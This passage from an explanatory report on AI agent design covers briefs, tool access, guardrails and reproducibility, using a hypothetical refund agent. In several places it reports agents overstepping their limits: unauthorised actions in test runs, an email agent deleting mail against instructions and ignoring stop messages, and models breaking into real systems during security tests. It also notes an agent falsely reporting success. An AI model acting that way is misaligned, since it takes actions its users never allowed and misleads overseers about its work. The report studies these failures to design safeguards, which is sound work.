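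*On the Impact of AGENTS.md Files on the Efficiency of AI Coding Agents* (Lulla, Mohsenimofidi and colleagues, 2026) reports that, on 124 code changes from ten projects, agents with the file had a median running time about 29 per cent shorter and produced about 17 per cent less text. The study focused on efficiency, so it doesn't contradict the finding on success rates, but the two conflict on cost. The content of the files may explain some of the conflict. A line giving the location of the tests saves the agent a search, while a line requiring a full test run after every edit adds work.

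Longer lists of rules are also harder to follow. *How Many Instructions Can LLMs Follow at Once?* (Jaroslawicz, Whiting and colleagues, 2025) tested 20 models by asking them to write a business report that included up to 500 specified keywords. With all 500, even the best model included only 68 per cent of them. The models were more likely to follow instructions near the start of the list.

Current models probably do better, and including a keyword is quite different from obeying a refund policy. Still, small failure rates add up over a long list of rules, as they do over the steps of a long task. The shop should put its most important rules first and delete those that make no difference. The refund tool can enforce rules that software can check, such as the refund limit, so the shop can leave them out of the brief.

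### How often agents exceed their authority

In Zhang and colleagues' tests, agents took at least one unauthorised action in 19.2 per cent of runs. The rate ranged from 10.5 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol to 26.6 per cent for GLM 5.3, both at high reasoning effort in OpenAI's harness. The researchers based the tasks on 44 documented cases in which real agents had overstepped, and made sure that agents could always finish the task without overstepping.

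*SNARE* (2026), a test of coding agents on harmless requests, produced a similar figure of 19.51 per cent over 10,000 runs. The agreement is partly a coincidence, because both teams chose situations where an agent was likely to go wrong. Qu and colleagues' average was 10.8 per cent. The shop cannot tell from any of these figures how many of its 1,000 monthly requests would go wrong. Zhang and colleagues' count could also be too low for their own tasks, because it includes only the unauthorised actions they listed in advance.

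The comparisons within the study are more useful than the overall rate:

- Among runs that completed the task, 19.1 per cent included an unauthorised action. A shop that checks only whether the customer got an answer would miss all of these.
- More reasoning made almost no difference overall, with rates of 19.3 per cent at low effort and 19.1 per cent at high effort.
- Ordinary pressures led to more overstepping than malicious instructions planted in the agent's surroundings, at 23.5 against 17.6 per cent on matched tasks.

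The last result suggests the shop should test its brief with everyday complications as well as attacks. For example, a polite customer with a 45-day-old order might mention a second broken item and ask the agent to "sort everything out". An agent that resists a forged message from the manager could still be too generous with this customer.

### An email agent that lost its instruction

An agent can also start with a clear limit and lose it during the run. SmarterArticles' *AI Agents Overstep One in Five* (2026) describes one case. On 23 February 2026, Summer Yue, director of alignment at Meta Superintelligence Labs, connected an open-source agent called OpenClaw to a real email account. Yue asked it to suggest messages to archive or delete, and to wait for approval before acting. The agent began deleting mail without approval. It kept going when Yue sent messages from a phone telling it to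 stop, so Yue had to run to the computer to stop it.

The same setup had worked for weeks on a test inbox. The real inbox was much larger, and the rule about waiting appears to have been lost when the software condensed the mail to fit the model's memory. A model can take in only a limited amount of text at once, so when a run gets too long, the harness may summarise or remove the older parts, including instructions given at the beginning. A summary can easily keep the list of emails but omit the sentence that forbids deleting them.

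When Yue asked whether it remembered the rule, the agent replied that it did and had violated it. This reply is weak evidence about the cause. Yue's question mentioned the rule, so the model could have said it remembered even if the rule was no longer in its prompt when it deleted the mail. The exact prompt sent before the first deletion would show whether the rule was still there, which is a good reason for a harness to save every prompt.

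The shop can reduce this risk by having the harness insert the full brief into every prompt, separately from the history it condenses. The shop should also test the agent on its longest cases, such as a customer who has sent 60 emails about one order, because a short test may never trigger the condensing. Neither measure guarantees that the model will follow the brief, whereas a read-only login would have made the deletions impossible.

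### When a written assumption is false

An agent can remember its brief perfectly and still do harm if the brief is wrong. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, published by Anthropic in September 2026, describes several such incidents. During security tests, people had told Claude models that they were working in a simulation, but a configuration error had connected the models to the internet. The models broke into real outside systems after discounting evidence that their surroundings were real and pursuing their tasks recklessly. Anthropic judged the behaviour misaligned and found no attempt by the models to conceal it.

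The people who set up the tests mistakenly gave the models a false statement about the simulation, and the models were wrong to give it more weight than what they could observe. A brief can address the models' mistake by stating, for each important assumption, what would show that it is false and what to do in that case. Software or a person should also check each of these assumptions before the run, since the model may miss the sign or explain it away.

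For the refund agent, these pairs might be:

| Assumption | Check before the run | Sign that it is false | What the agent should do |
|---|---|---|---|
| The policy document is current | The harness compares its date with the shop's website | A customer quotes a different refund period from the website | Ask a clerk before deciding |
| The delivery date is correct | A clerk compares a sample with the courier's records | The customer reports a later delivery | Ask a clerk before refusing |
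| This is a test and no money will move | The harness confirms that the refund tool uses a test account | A payment returns a real bank reference | Stop and report it |

The third assumption is the most dangerous. The shop planned to test its agent on 50 old requests, five times each. If an engineer copied the order system but left the refund tool connected to the real bank account, the agent could send up to 250 real payments after being told in its brief that none of them counted. A test account that cannot pay anyone would prevent this even if the agent ignored every sign that the payments were real.

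## How wide to make the action space

A test account cannot pay anyone, but the live refund agent must be able to, so the shop needs other ways to narrow the agent's action space (the tool calls it can make). Each restriction may rule out an action that some customer needs.

### Six ways to narrow it

The methods below limit different things, and the shop can combine them.

| Method | In the refund case | What can still go wrong |
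|---|---|---|
| Fewer tools | The agent has no tool for store credit or for editing orders | It can misuse the tools it has |
| Narrower arguments | The refund tool takes an item and a quantity, and looks up the price itself | The agent can pick the wrong item |
| Read-only access | The account behind "read order" cannot change an order | The agent can copy private data into an email |
| Scoped credentials | The harness gets a short-lived credential that works only for this customer's order | The agent can refund that order wrongly |
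| A sandbox | Code that the agent writes can reach one folder and no outside websites | The code can misuse whatever it can still reach |
| A fixed sequence of steps | Ordinary code reads the order, checks the date and pays, while the model judges the damage | The model can misjudge the damage |

Narrower arguments make the most difference here. If the refund tool accepts only an item and a quantity, instead of any amount, the agent cannot request a $400 refund for a $40 kettle. But the tool also cannot issue partial refunds, so a customer who would keep a scratched kettle for $10 back has to wait for a clerk. Similarly, removing the email tool's address argument would enforce the shop's rule on who may receive email.

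An agent's credentials affect both what it can do and what the records show. *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (South, 2025), a paper for the OpenID Foundation, recommends giving agents the least access they need, since their behaviour is hard to predict. It also advises against letting an agent act under a person's own login. If the refund agent used a clerk's login, the payment log would show that the clerk had paid the $400. A delegated credential names both the clerk and the agent.

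The refund agent runs no code, so a sandbox would add little. It would matter more for an agent that writes scripts to compile the monthly refund report.

### A fixed workflow or a free loop

In a fixed workflow, engineers set the order of the steps and call the model only inside some of them. The free agent loop makes five model calls for the kettle complaint, one for each of four tool calls and one for the closing message. A workflow could need only two, one to judge the complaint and one to write the email. But the shop has to know the steps before any customer writes in, and pay someone to program them.

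Customs classification is a task whose steps people do know in advance. Every traded product needs a code that determines the duty on it. The first two digits give a chapter of the tariff, the first four a heading and the first six a subheading, and countries then add digits of their own. Zhang, Zhuang and colleagues (2026), in *A Deterministic Agentic Workflow for HS Tariff Classification*, built a workflow around this structure, with members of the team from China's customs administration. It has six stages:

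1. The model extracts the product's material, form and function from the description.
2. A search finds about 40 possible headings.
3. The model cuts these to about ten, using only the text of the headings.
4. The software loads the legal notes for those headings, some of which exclude particular goods, and the model cuts the list to three.
5. The model chooses a six-digit subheading.
6. The model scores the final candidates and cites the rules for and against each.

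Before running any of this, the team had to sort the tariff's notes into rules that include goods, exclude them or set priorities between headings. The rules for the affected chapters need updating whenever the tariff changes, typically once a year in China.

The team tested the workflow on 632 products that *HSCodeComp* (Yang, Lan and colleagues, 2025) had used to test agents that were free to search the web and choose their own steps.

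| System | Correct to four digits | Correct to six digits |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 without tools | 70.9% | 60.0% |
| Best free agent, using GPT-5 | 72.1% | 62.4% |
| Fixed workflow, using Qwen3.6-plus | 75.0% | 64.2% |

The systems use different models, and the two GPT-5 systems in the table also saw product photographs, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of fixing the steps. The 1.8-point lead at six digits is about one standard error. The figures suggest that fixing the steps did not reduce accuracy on this task, but they don't show that it helped. The free agent's tools helped most at ten digits, where they raised GPT-5's accuracy from 29.3 to 46.8 per cent. The workflow does not attempt the national digits that the benchmark uses.

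The workflow does make errors easier to trace. Of its 158 wrong four-digit answers, 102 came from the fourth stage, where the model kept the right heading but ranked another one first. In 35 cases, the second-stage search never found the right heading, and no later stage could recover it because each one chooses only from the list it receives. An agent free to choose its own steps could have searched again with different words.

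Expert rules also seem easier for an agent to use when it receives each one at the step where it applies. When Yang and colleagues gave the best free agent a set of expert-written decision rules, its ten-digit accuracy fell from 46.8 to 43.8 per cent, although another agent improved slightly.

Some of the workflow's apparent errors may be mistakes in the benchmark. For a self-adhesive film for phone screens, the workflow chose the heading for self-adhesive plastics, while the official answer was "other articles of plastics". Zhang, Zhuang and colleagues had another model and a customs expert review all 226 disagreements at the six-digit level. They judged the workflow's answer better supported in 96 cases and the official answer better in 34. Another 83 were arguable, and 13 had faulty data. The paper reports a corrected accuracy of about 85.8 per cent, but counting the 96 better-supported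 answers and the 13 cases with faulty data as correct gives only 81.5 per cent. The review could only raise the score, because nobody rechecked the answers that agreed with the benchmark.

A refund workflow would also get requests that don't fit it, such as a complaint about two orders in one message or a request to cancel an order that hasn't arrived. If the model can only answer "damaged" or "not damaged", it will force these messages into one of the two categories. The workflow needs a third answer, "something else", that sends the case to a clerk. A free agent could look up the second order itself, but it might also invent a remedy that the shop doesn't offer. The workflow suits the shop if few requests end in "something else", which the shop can estimate by sorting a few hundred old requests.

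### The bounded-autonomy experiment

Developers can also let the model choose the order of its actions and put checks around each one. Sohail and Haider (2026), in *Bounded Autonomy for Enterprise AI*, did this in a working business application that manages clients, tasks and invoices. Their system has four main parts:

- **Typed action contracts.** For each action, developers declare what inputs it takes, who may use it, how to check the inputs and which of the application's own functions carries it out.
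- **Permission filtering.** Before the model sees the list of actions, software removes those that the current user may not perform. For one restricted user, it left three of the six.
- **Validation.** Software checks the inputs against the rules for the application's ordinary forms before anything changes. If a name matches several clients, the software returns all of them and waits for a choice.
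- **Confirmation.** For sensitive or multi-step work, the software shows the user the planned actions, and the user can approve them, remove one or cancel.

Sohail and Haider ran 25 tasks with permission filtering, validation and confirmation on, and again with all three off. The contracts stayed in place both times, so the model always had a defined list of actions.

| | All layers on | Three layers off |
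|---|---|---|
| Tasks completed | 23 of 25 | 17 of 25 |
| Unsafe executions | 0 | 2 |
| Tasks in which a person stepped in | 8 | 0 |
| Average time per routine action | about 6.0 seconds | about 4.5 seconds |

Both unsafe executions changed the wrong client's record. In one task, a user asked to update "John's phone number" when there were three Johns. With the layers off, the model picked one and reported success, but the user found that it had applied the wrong data. The application's server allowed the change because the user had permission to edit all three records. It did block three actions that the user had no permission for, so the existing checks were useful even without the new layers.

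Validation errors helped because the model receives them as the result of its tool call and can act on them. When a user asked for a new client record for Acme, the full system replied that the email address and phone number were missing. The model asked the user for both and finished in one round. With validation off, the model received only "Failed to create client", guessed at values, and succeeded on the third attempt. This still counted as a completed task in the experiment, although the new record may contain invented contact details.

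However, both versions completed all four tasks with incomplete requests, so missing details don't explain the gap in completion. Of the six extra tasks the full system completed, three involved ambiguous names, two were multi-step and one was routine. The list of matching clients, which is also a kind of validation error, led the model to ask about an ambiguous name instead of guessing. Sohail and Haider attribute the multi-step gains to the pause for approval, which stopped the model from sending every action at once.

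Some of the benefit came from people, because a user chose the right John and approved the plans, whereas the other version had no human help. The result is therefore evidence for the whole arrangement, including its users, and weaker evidence for the software checks alone.

The sample is also small. Fisher's exact test on 23 against 17 gives a *p*-value of about 0.07, so a gap at least this large would appear about 7 per cent of the time if the layers made no difference. That test treats the two sets of runs as unrelated, but they used the same tasks. A paired test (McNemar's) gives about 0.03, because all six tasks with different results favoured the full system. For unsafe executions alone, two against none gives a *p*-value of about 0.49.

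The study's design limits the result more than the statistics do. Sohail and Haider tested their own system on tasks they wrote to provoke the failures the system was meant to prevent. They ran each task once per version, with one older and fairly weak model, GPT-4o-mini. They also switched off three layers together, so nobody can tell how much each contributed. They leave testing one layer at a time to future work.

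The shop can still adopt the easiest part by having its refund tool return "refused: delivered 45 days ago, limit 30 days" instead of "error". The agent could then explain the refusal to the customer without guessing the cause.

### The case for general tools

Six actions were enough for that application's tests. Where tasks vary more, a list of narrow tools will have gaps. Bechard, Marquez Ayala and colleagues (2026), in *Terminal Agents Suffice for Enterprise Automation*, gave agents 729 tasks on three business platforms: ServiceNow, GitLab and ERPNext. Some agents had catalogues of narrow tools, such as "create incident". Others had a web browser, or a terminal in which they could run any command. In a further test, agents had a single general tool that could send any request to the platform's API, the interface that other programs use. The results for Claude Sonnet 4.6 were:

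| What the agent could use | Tasks completed | Average cost per task |
|---|---|---|
| Catalogue of narrow tools | 32.9% | $0.51 |
| Web browser | 72.2% | $3.29 |
| Terminal | 72.7% | $0.56 |
| One general API tool | 73.5% | $0.15 |

Missing tools caused much of the difference. The ServiceNow catalogue had 83 tools, but 210 of the 330 ServiceNow tasks needed an action that none of them could perform. When asked to order an iPad, one agent found the item but had no tool for ordering it, so it opened a support ticket instead. On the 444 tasks that every kind of agent could in principle do, agents with narrow tools still completed only 51.6 per cent, compared with 72.7 per cent for agents with a terminal. The tools often accepted too few arguments. A tool might expose a handful of fields when the API accepts dozens.

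Bechard and colleagues used publicly available tool catalogues without adapting them. A shop that writes four tools for one kind of request should have far fewer gaps, so the results count more against unadapted catalogues than against narrow tools in general. The terminal agent also succeeded often but not consistently. With Claude Opus 4.6, it completed 79.1 per cent of ServiceNow tasks but handled all ten variations of a task for only 40.6 per cent of task types.

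General tools also give an agent more ways to do harm. On tasks that asked only for information, terminal agents tried to change something in 9 of 465 runs, compared with 2 of 466 for agents with narrow tools. In one of these tasks, a user asked to see an access token for a news feed, and three of the four models tried to replace it. These numbers are small, but the study included no attackers, and its researchers do not claim it shows that terminal agents are ready to work unsupervised.

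*MCP vs CLI for AI Agents* (2026) notes that command-line tools give an agent full capability by default, while declared tools expose only the listed operations and allow permissions and a clear log for each one.

Bechard and colleagues argue that the credential determines what an agent can access. A list of permitted commands is weak protection, because one command that sends web requests gives access to the entire API, and an agent denied that command can write a short script instead. On 12 ServiceNow tasks, agents with narrow tools also reached data that no tool was meant to expose, by using one of the tools to create and run code on the server. The researchers recommend a sandbox that can connect only to the platform, with a separate program that holds the credential, attaches it to each request and keeps a log. Their own test system did not yet work this way.

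A credential may not restrict the refund agent precisely enough. A payment service might let an account issue refunds but have no way to limit each one to the price of the item. If the shop gave the agent a general API tool, it would have to add that check to the program that holds the credential, which would mean rebuilding most of the narrow refund tool.

### How the number of tools affects accuracy

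Every tool's description takes up space in the prompt. *The 99% Success Paradox* (2026) cites guidance from Anthropic in which 58 tools used about 55,000 tokens before the agent read any request. According to the same guidance, the most common failures are choosing the wrong tool and passing the wrong arguments, especially when tools have similar names.

A long list of tools can lower accuracy, but the effect on finished work depends on the model. Kher, DK and colleagues (2026), in *TRACER*, tested agents on retail and telecom tasks with 128 tools. Their software compared the calls an agent had already made with successful past runs and showed only the tools most likely to come next. GPT-5.4 picked the expected tool 57.2 per cent of the time with all 128 tools and 61.9 per cent with five. Shorter lists gave it no real gain in completing whole requests by itself, with 58.3 per cent success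 at the best setting and 58.2 per cent with the full list. The smaller GPT-5.4-mini gained up to 15.2 points.

The model also sometimes chose a broad tool when a specific one was right. For tasks that needed one of five specialised order tools, such as the one for adding a gift message, GPT-5.4 chose the general order lookup 36.4 per cent of the time. With the shorter lists, this fell to 16.4 per cent.

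A short list helps only if it contains the right tool. In a smaller version of the test with 46 tools, Grok 4 chose correctly 62.4 per cent of the time from the full list, but 35.8 per cent when simpler software picked ten tools by comparing their descriptions with the conversation. *How Many Tools Should an LLM Agent See?* (2026) describes the same trade-off. Claude Sonnet 4.6 chose correctly 93.1 per cent of the time when the length of the list varied with the request, and 87.1 per cent when it was always given five tools. But on a set of 3,251 tools, the fixed list of five included the right tool slightly more often overall.

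The number of tools alone is a poor guide to how well an agent will perform. GitLab's catalogue had 81 tools, almost as many as ServiceNow's, yet Claude Sonnet 4.6 completed 45.2 per cent of the GitLab tasks and 11.5 per cent of the ServiceNow ones. *When Single-Agent with Skills Replace Multi-Agent Systems and When They Fail* (2026), which studied packaged instructions called skills, found that accuracy falls mainly because some options are easy to confuse. The shop would probably gain more by merging two similar tools than by removing an unrelated one.

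Hiding a tool from the prompt doesn't necessarily remove it from the action space. If the harness still runs calls to hidden tools, a model can use one by guessing its name or reading it in a customer's message. The harness should reject any call to a tool that the agent isn't allowed to use at that point.

### A test for each tool

The shop can settle most of these choices by checking, for each tool, which tasks fail without it and the worst harm it could do. To find which tasks need the tool, the shop can rerun its 50 old requests without it and count the extra failures. To find the worst harm, the shop should assume that the model passes the most harmful arguments the tool accepts, and check what the account behind the tool would allow.

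The results might look like this (the counts are invented):

| Tool | Extra failures without it | Worst it can do | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read order | 50 of 50 | Show one customer another's address | Keep, but let the harness fill in the order number |
| Read policy | 0, if the harness puts the policy in the prompt | Nothing serious | Remove, so that every run starts with the policy |
| Issue refund | 35 | Pay out the daily cap of $5,000 | Keep, with an item and a quantity as its only arguments |
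| Send email | 50 | Promise the customer something false | Keep, with the address fixed |
| Search all orders | 2, where the customer gave no order number | Expose every customer's data | Leave out |
| Terminal | 0 | Anything its credentials and network allow | Leave out |

Whether to let the agent search all orders is the only close decision. At two failures in 50, a clerk would have to look up about 40 requests a month. If that became too much work, the shop could add a narrower search that returns only orders placed from the email address that sent the complaint.

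## What guardrails do to reproducibility

The refund agent now has only a few tools, and guardrails can check each tool call it makes. These checks sometimes make repeated runs more alike, but they can also leave the differences in place or add new ones.

### Six kinds of guardrail

Whether a guardrail will decide the same way next time depends on how it reaches its decision.

| Kind | In the refund case | Same verdict every time? | What it cannot detect |
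|---|---|---|---|
| Validator | Rejects a refund for three kettles if the customer bought one | Yes | A valid call for the wrong item |
| State machine, which fixes the steps that may follow each other | Allows a refund only after the agent has read the order | Yes, after the same earlier steps | Whether the agent understood the order |
| Spending cap | Blocks refunds beyond $5,000 in a day | Only if earlier spending is the same | A wrong refund below the cap |
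| Symbolic policy rule, written as program code | Rejects orders delivered more than 30 days ago | Yes, with the same records and date | Anything missing from the records, such as whether the kettle is cracked |
| Model-based judge | A second model decides whether the complaint is believable | No | Problems that the second model overlooks |
| Retry limit | Sends the case to a clerk after three rejected calls | The limit is fixed, but the number of rejections varies | Whether the next attempt would have worked |

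Sohail and Haider's typed action contracts are a form of validator. Some coding agents use a model-based judge to decide which actions can skip an approval prompt.

A fixed check can give different results if any of its inputs change. Suppose a shop caps refunds at $5,000 a day, and two customers want refunds for identical cracked kettles, one at 9 a.m. and one at 5 p.m. If other refunds use up the $5,000 in between, the cap allows the first refund and blocks the second. The shop should therefore reset the day's refund total, as well as the orders, before each test run.

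Fixed checks can also repeat a mistake, for example by rejecting a valid refund in every run because the order record contains the wrong delivery date.

### Rules in code instead of in the prompt

In *Don't Make Models Guess Security and Safety*, Hong, She and colleagues (2026) studied how many of an agent's rules ordinary code can enforce, using the rules for an airline's customer service agent, an in-car voice assistant and an assistant for medical records. They call these code checks symbolic guardrails. Code could enforce 93 of the 126 rules, or 74 per cent. Almost all of the 93 needed only simple checks, such as confirming that a ticket belongs to the customer who wants to cancel it. A language model generated the medical rules, so the share might differ for rules written by a hospital.

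The remaining rules concerned tone, invented information, the order of a conversation, or common sense. For example, the airline's agent may not offer compensation unless the customer explicitly asks for it, and it is hard to write code that recognizes every such request. A developer could block the compensation tool until the customer replies with exactly the word "compensation". This rule would work the same way every time, but it would also block the tool for a customer who wrote "I want my money back".

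The researchers then ran the agents with the rules only in the prompt, and again with code also enforcing them. In the first condition, the same checks ran silently and recorded violations without blocking anything.

| Tasks and model | Runs that broke an enforceable rule, prompt only | Task success, prompt only | Task success with checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Airline, GPT-4o | 52% | 36% | 48% |
| Airline, GPT-5 | 20% | 68% | 70% |
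| In-car assistant, GPT-5 | 21% | 59% | 72% |
| Medical records, GPT-5 | 23% | 59% | 67% |

With the checks on, violations fell to zero because the software rejected every call that broke one of these rules. Task success rose in all four comparisons, although people often worry that guardrails stop agents from finishing their work. The gains on the 50 airline tasks could easily be chance (*p* = 0.18 for GPT-4o and 1.00 for GPT-5), but the other two were statistically significant. In the medical tests, an agent with two general tools and no checks succeeded 64 per cent of the time, so much of the gain there only made up for a loss from switching to narrower tools.

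Hong and colleagues suggest that the agent succeeded more often because error messages let it correct itself, as validation errors did in Sohail and Haider's experiment.

The study did not measure agreement between runs, which depends on what the agent does after a rejection. Suppose the refund agent correctly refuses to refund a 45-day-old order in nine runs out of ten and pays in the tenth. Two runs then agree with probability 0.82. If the refund tool enforces the 30-day limit, it blocks every wrong payment, and all runs end the same way if the agent responds to each rejection by refusing the customer. But if the agent passes half of the rejected cases to a clerk and refuses the rest, 5 per cent of all runs end with a clerk and the probability of agreement is 0.905.

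A rule written in the prompt may have no effect. *MetaAct* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested the same rules in the prompt and in code in two simulations. In ScienceWorld, where agents carry out school science experiments, agents broke the rules in 70 per cent of episodes whether or not the prompt stated them. When code blocked the forbidden actions, the rate was zero. In WebShop, a simulated online shop, the rate was 40 per cent without the rules, 39 per cent with them in the prompt and 1 per cent with them in code.

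Blocking an action worked best when the agent also received an explanation. In a ScienceWorld test with GPT-4.1-mini, sending the agent a message about the rule it broke raised the task score by 5.65 points but didn't prevent every violation. Blocking the action and sending the message prevented every violation and raised the score by 8.63 points.

A badly written rule can block correct actions. In *MetaAct*, a model proposes rules based on past failures, and software checks them against recorded runs before anyone uses them. An early attempt that used only failed runs produced rules that wrongly blocked 61.4 per cent of successful runs. The shop should likewise test a new rule on last month's correct refunds, and log violations for a while before letting the rule block anything.

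### Dhage's experiment

Guardrails that fix the order of an agent's steps ought to have the clearest effect on reproducibility. Dhage (2026), in *Harness Engineering for Predictable Agentic Systems*, tested this on two made-up office tasks, each with four steps in a fixed order. In one, the agent calculated expected losses on 12 loans, four of which had deliberately invalid data. In the other, it sorted ten contract clauses into categories by keyword. Two small models, Qwen-2.5-7B and Gemma-3-27B, did each task 100 times under each condition.

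The first set of guardrails, which Dhage calls a harness, had four parts:

- A state machine allowed the steps only in the fixed order.
- Each step had one permitted tool, and the model had to call it.
- A validator checked the form of each tool's output before the next step began.
- If the output failed the check, the agent could retry a limited number of times before the run stopped.

The main measure was the share of runs whose complete trace exactly matched the most common one. A trace contained the plan the agent wrote at the start, its tools, its steps and its final output. Dhage later added a check on the plan, and the table gives the results for all three conditions.

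| Task and model | No guardrails | First set | First set and checked plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loans, Qwen | 0.91 | 0.93 | 0.980 |
| Contract, Qwen | 0.79 | 0.68 | 1.000 |
| Loans, Gemma | 0.42 | 0.55 | 1.000 |
| Contract, Gemma | 0.56 | 0.38 | 1.000 |

The first set of guardrails improved exact-match reproducibility for Gemma on the loans and reduced it for both models on the contract. The small change for Qwen on the loans was not statistically significant.

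The cause was the wording of the plans. Even without guardrails, successful runs were almost identical in their choice of tools, order of steps and final output. But the plans were free text, so a plan containing "load_document" did not match one containing "Load Document". Dhage concludes that the score depended on which phrasing happened to be most common in a batch of 100 runs.

A simpler statistical test than Dhage's gives results that fit this explanation. Dhage's test, which shuffles runs between conditions, gives *p*-values of 0.038 or less for all three changes. The simpler test, which compares two proportions, gives about 0.08 for the change from 0.79 to 0.68 and about 0.07 for the change from 0.42 to 0.55, so those two could well be chance. It gives 0.01 for the fall from 0.56 to 0.38.

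In the last condition, the agent had to write its plan as a list of steps and tools in a set format. Software compared the list with the permitted sequence and could ask for a new plan up to twice. No tool could run until a plan passed. Three of the four combinations then reached 1.000. Qwen reached 0.980 on the loans because it failed to call a required tool in two runs, even after retries. The paper's abstract gives 1.000 for all four combinations, but its results table and text give 0.980 for Qwen on the loans.

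Part of the gain comes from how the software records plans. Once a plan passes, the log stores a standardised list of steps and tools instead of the model's own wording. These tasks allow only one order of steps and one tool per step, so only one plan can pass, and every accepted plan looks identical in the log. The agents' behaviour changed much less than the scores, and their task success had been between 0.97 and 1.00 from the start. A fairer comparison would also remove the plan's wording from the traces of runs without guardrails.

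The checked plan can still catch a missing step before any tool runs, and an auditor can compare standardised plans easily. But a log should also keep failed attempts, because without them a run that needed three attempts could look the same as one that needed one. *R-LAM* (2026), an earlier system that checks each action before it runs, records failed actions and links later recovery steps to them.

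The guardrails affected cost as well. With the checked plan, the agents used 15 to 17 per cent fewer tokens than without guardrails. Speed depended on the model:

| Task and model | Median time compared with no guardrails | Compared with the first set |
|---|---|---|
| Loans, Qwen | −14.2% | −12.1% |
| Contract, Qwen | −24.7% | −21.2% |
| Loans, Gemma | +47.0% | +23.6% |
| Contract, Gemma | +41.4% | +14.7% |

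This is probably because Gemma needed more attempts to write an acceptable plan, though Dhage did not count them. The requests also went through a third-party service, which may have added delays.

Both tasks have a fixed path and a known answer, and Dhage warns against applying the results to tasks that branch or need judgement. For the refund agent, the results are most relevant to reading the order and checking the date. They provide little evidence of whether the agent will judge a photograph of a cracked kettle the same way twice.

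### The Beer Game

Different wording in a plan did no harm in Dhage's tasks, but when several agents depend on each other, a small difference in one decision can change what all the others do. *Reliability and Effectiveness of Autonomous AI Agents in Supply Chain Management* (Long, Simchi-Levi and colleagues, 2026) studied this with the Beer Game, a management exercise from the 1960s.

Language model agents played a supply chain game 30 times, with the same customer demand in every run. They took the roles of a retailer, a wholesaler, a distributor and a factory, each deciding every week how many cases of beer to order from the next stage up the chain. Each unsold case costs 0.50 a week to store, and each case owed to a buyer costs 1.00 a week. Deliveries take two weeks, and only the retailer knows what customers are buying.

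In the best configuration, the agents' average costs were up to 80 per cent below those of student teams. The averages hid large differences between runs, as these results for 25-week games show:

| Model | Average cost | Highest cost in 30 runs | Variation between runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 3,927 | 8,644 | 45% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 4,026 | 8,912 | 52% |
| Qwen-3 4B | 1,585 | 2,847 | 26% |

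The last column is the coefficient of variation, which is the standard deviation divided by the mean.

In any given week, the retailer's orders were similar across runs, the wholesaler's varied more, and the distributor's and factory's varied the most. These differences also grew for each agent as the weeks went by. Long and colleagues call this the "agent bullwhip", after the bullwhip effect, the tendency of orders to swing more widely further up a supply chain.

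They measure how much variance grows from one agent to the next by dividing the variance of an agent's orders across runs by the variance for the agent below it in the same week. A ratio above 1 means the differences are growing. To measure growth over time, they divide an agent's variance in one week by its variance the week before.

Suppose the retailer orders 10 cases in one run and 8 in another. The wholesaler may take the larger order as a sign of rising demand and order 14. The beer takes two weeks to arrive, so the wholesaler may still be short the following week and order even more. By then the two runs differ in stock, unfilled orders and deliveries on the way, and these differences carry into every later decision.

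#### Separating demand from decisions

Orders can vary because customers buy different amounts or because the agents decide differently. If *q* is an agent's order and *D* is the path of customer demand, the variance of *q* splits into two parts:

Var(*q*) = Var(E[*q* | *D*]) + E[Var(*q* | *D*)]

The first part is how much the average order changes when demand changes. The second is how much orders still vary when demand is the same, so it measures the agents' own inconsistency. To isolate the second part, the researchers fixed customer demand at four cases every week. This made the first part zero, but orders still varied substantially, and the variation was again greater further up the chain and later in the game.

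A simplified mathematical model shows how quickly this can happen. Each agent forecasts demand from past orders, giving weight λ to the latest one, and aims to hold enough stock for θ weeks. Each agent's target also contains a random error with variance σ². The variance caused by these errors at stage *k* of the chain is then at least

2σ²(1 + Γ + … + Γᵏ⁻¹), where Γ = 1 + 2θλ + 2θ²λ²/(2 − λ)

With the illustrative values θ = 3 and λ = 0.2, Γ is 2.6. The variance is 2σ² for the retailer and at least 55.9σ² for the factory, about 28 times as much. The model allows negative orders, which can't occur in reality, so it is better for explaining the pattern than for predicting the size of the effect.

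#### Voting, retraining and a budget cap

A common remedy for inconsistent answers is to ask the model several times and take the most frequent answer. Long and colleagues did this for every order, with 10 samples and then with 100. Neither vote made the runs noticeably more alike, and taking the median instead gave similar results.

One possible reason comes from the simplified model. If voting removed 90 per cent of the random error in each decision, the factory's variance would still be almost three times the retailer's variance without voting. The researchers also argue that the agents had no sound ordering rule. The agents overreacted to shortages and ignored beer already on its way, and a vote among 100 samples can still result in the same mistake.

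Retraining gives some support for this view. The researchers had Qwen-3 4B play groups of simulated games, then trained it to favour decisions that led to lower later costs than the same agent's decisions in the same week of other games. When all four roles shared the retrained model, variation between runs fell from 26 to 13 per cent, and average cost fell from 1,585 to 952. When each role had its own model, trained only on that role's costs, the system did worse than without retraining.

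The simplest remedy was a guardrail that gave each agent a fixed budget and blocked any order exceeding its remaining funds. This reduced average costs by 25 per cent for GPT-5 mini, 39 per cent for GPT-4o mini and 41 per cent for Llama 4 Maverick. Llama 4 Maverick's standard deviation between runs also fell, from 46 to 37 per cent of its average cost. Because the average fell too, the standard deviation itself dropped by about half.

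The paper's table gives 52 per cent, not 46, for the same model without a cap, but that table covers 25-week games. The cost reductions match the results for 20-week games, and the 46 per cent probably comes from those too. Comparing 52 with 37 would therefore exaggerate the effect of the cap.

The paper gives results for both remedies with Qwen-3 4B in 25-week games:

| Qwen-3 4B | Average cost | Variation between runs | Highest cost in 30 runs |
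|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 1,585 | 26% | 2,847 |
| Budget cap | 22% lower | 12% | 45% lower |
| Retrained on the whole chain's games | 952 (40% lower) | 13% | 1,353 (52% lower) |

The cap made runs about as consistent as retraining did, but it saved less money. A cap stops the most extreme orders without teaching the agent to choose better ones. A cap also needs no access to the model's internals, which matters to a firm that rents its model from a provider.

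The cap was easier to choose in the experiment than it would be in practice. In the 25-week games, the researchers set it at twice the total customer demand, which they knew because they had designed the game. A real wholesaler would have to guess demand. A cap set too high would do little, and one set too low would stop the agent from meeting a real surge in demand.

The shop's refund requests are mostly separate, so one wrong refund doesn't lead to another. The Beer Game would be more relevant if a second agent used the refund records to decide how many kettles to reorder.

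### When the guardrail is a model

A budget cap needs only arithmetic, but some rules need judgement, which a second model can supply as a judge. Its verdicts may vary between runs for the same reasons as the agent's own actions. Suppose the refund agent requests the correct $40 refund in every run, and the judge wrongly blocks it one time in ten. The judge alone then lowers outcome consistency from 1 to 0.64.

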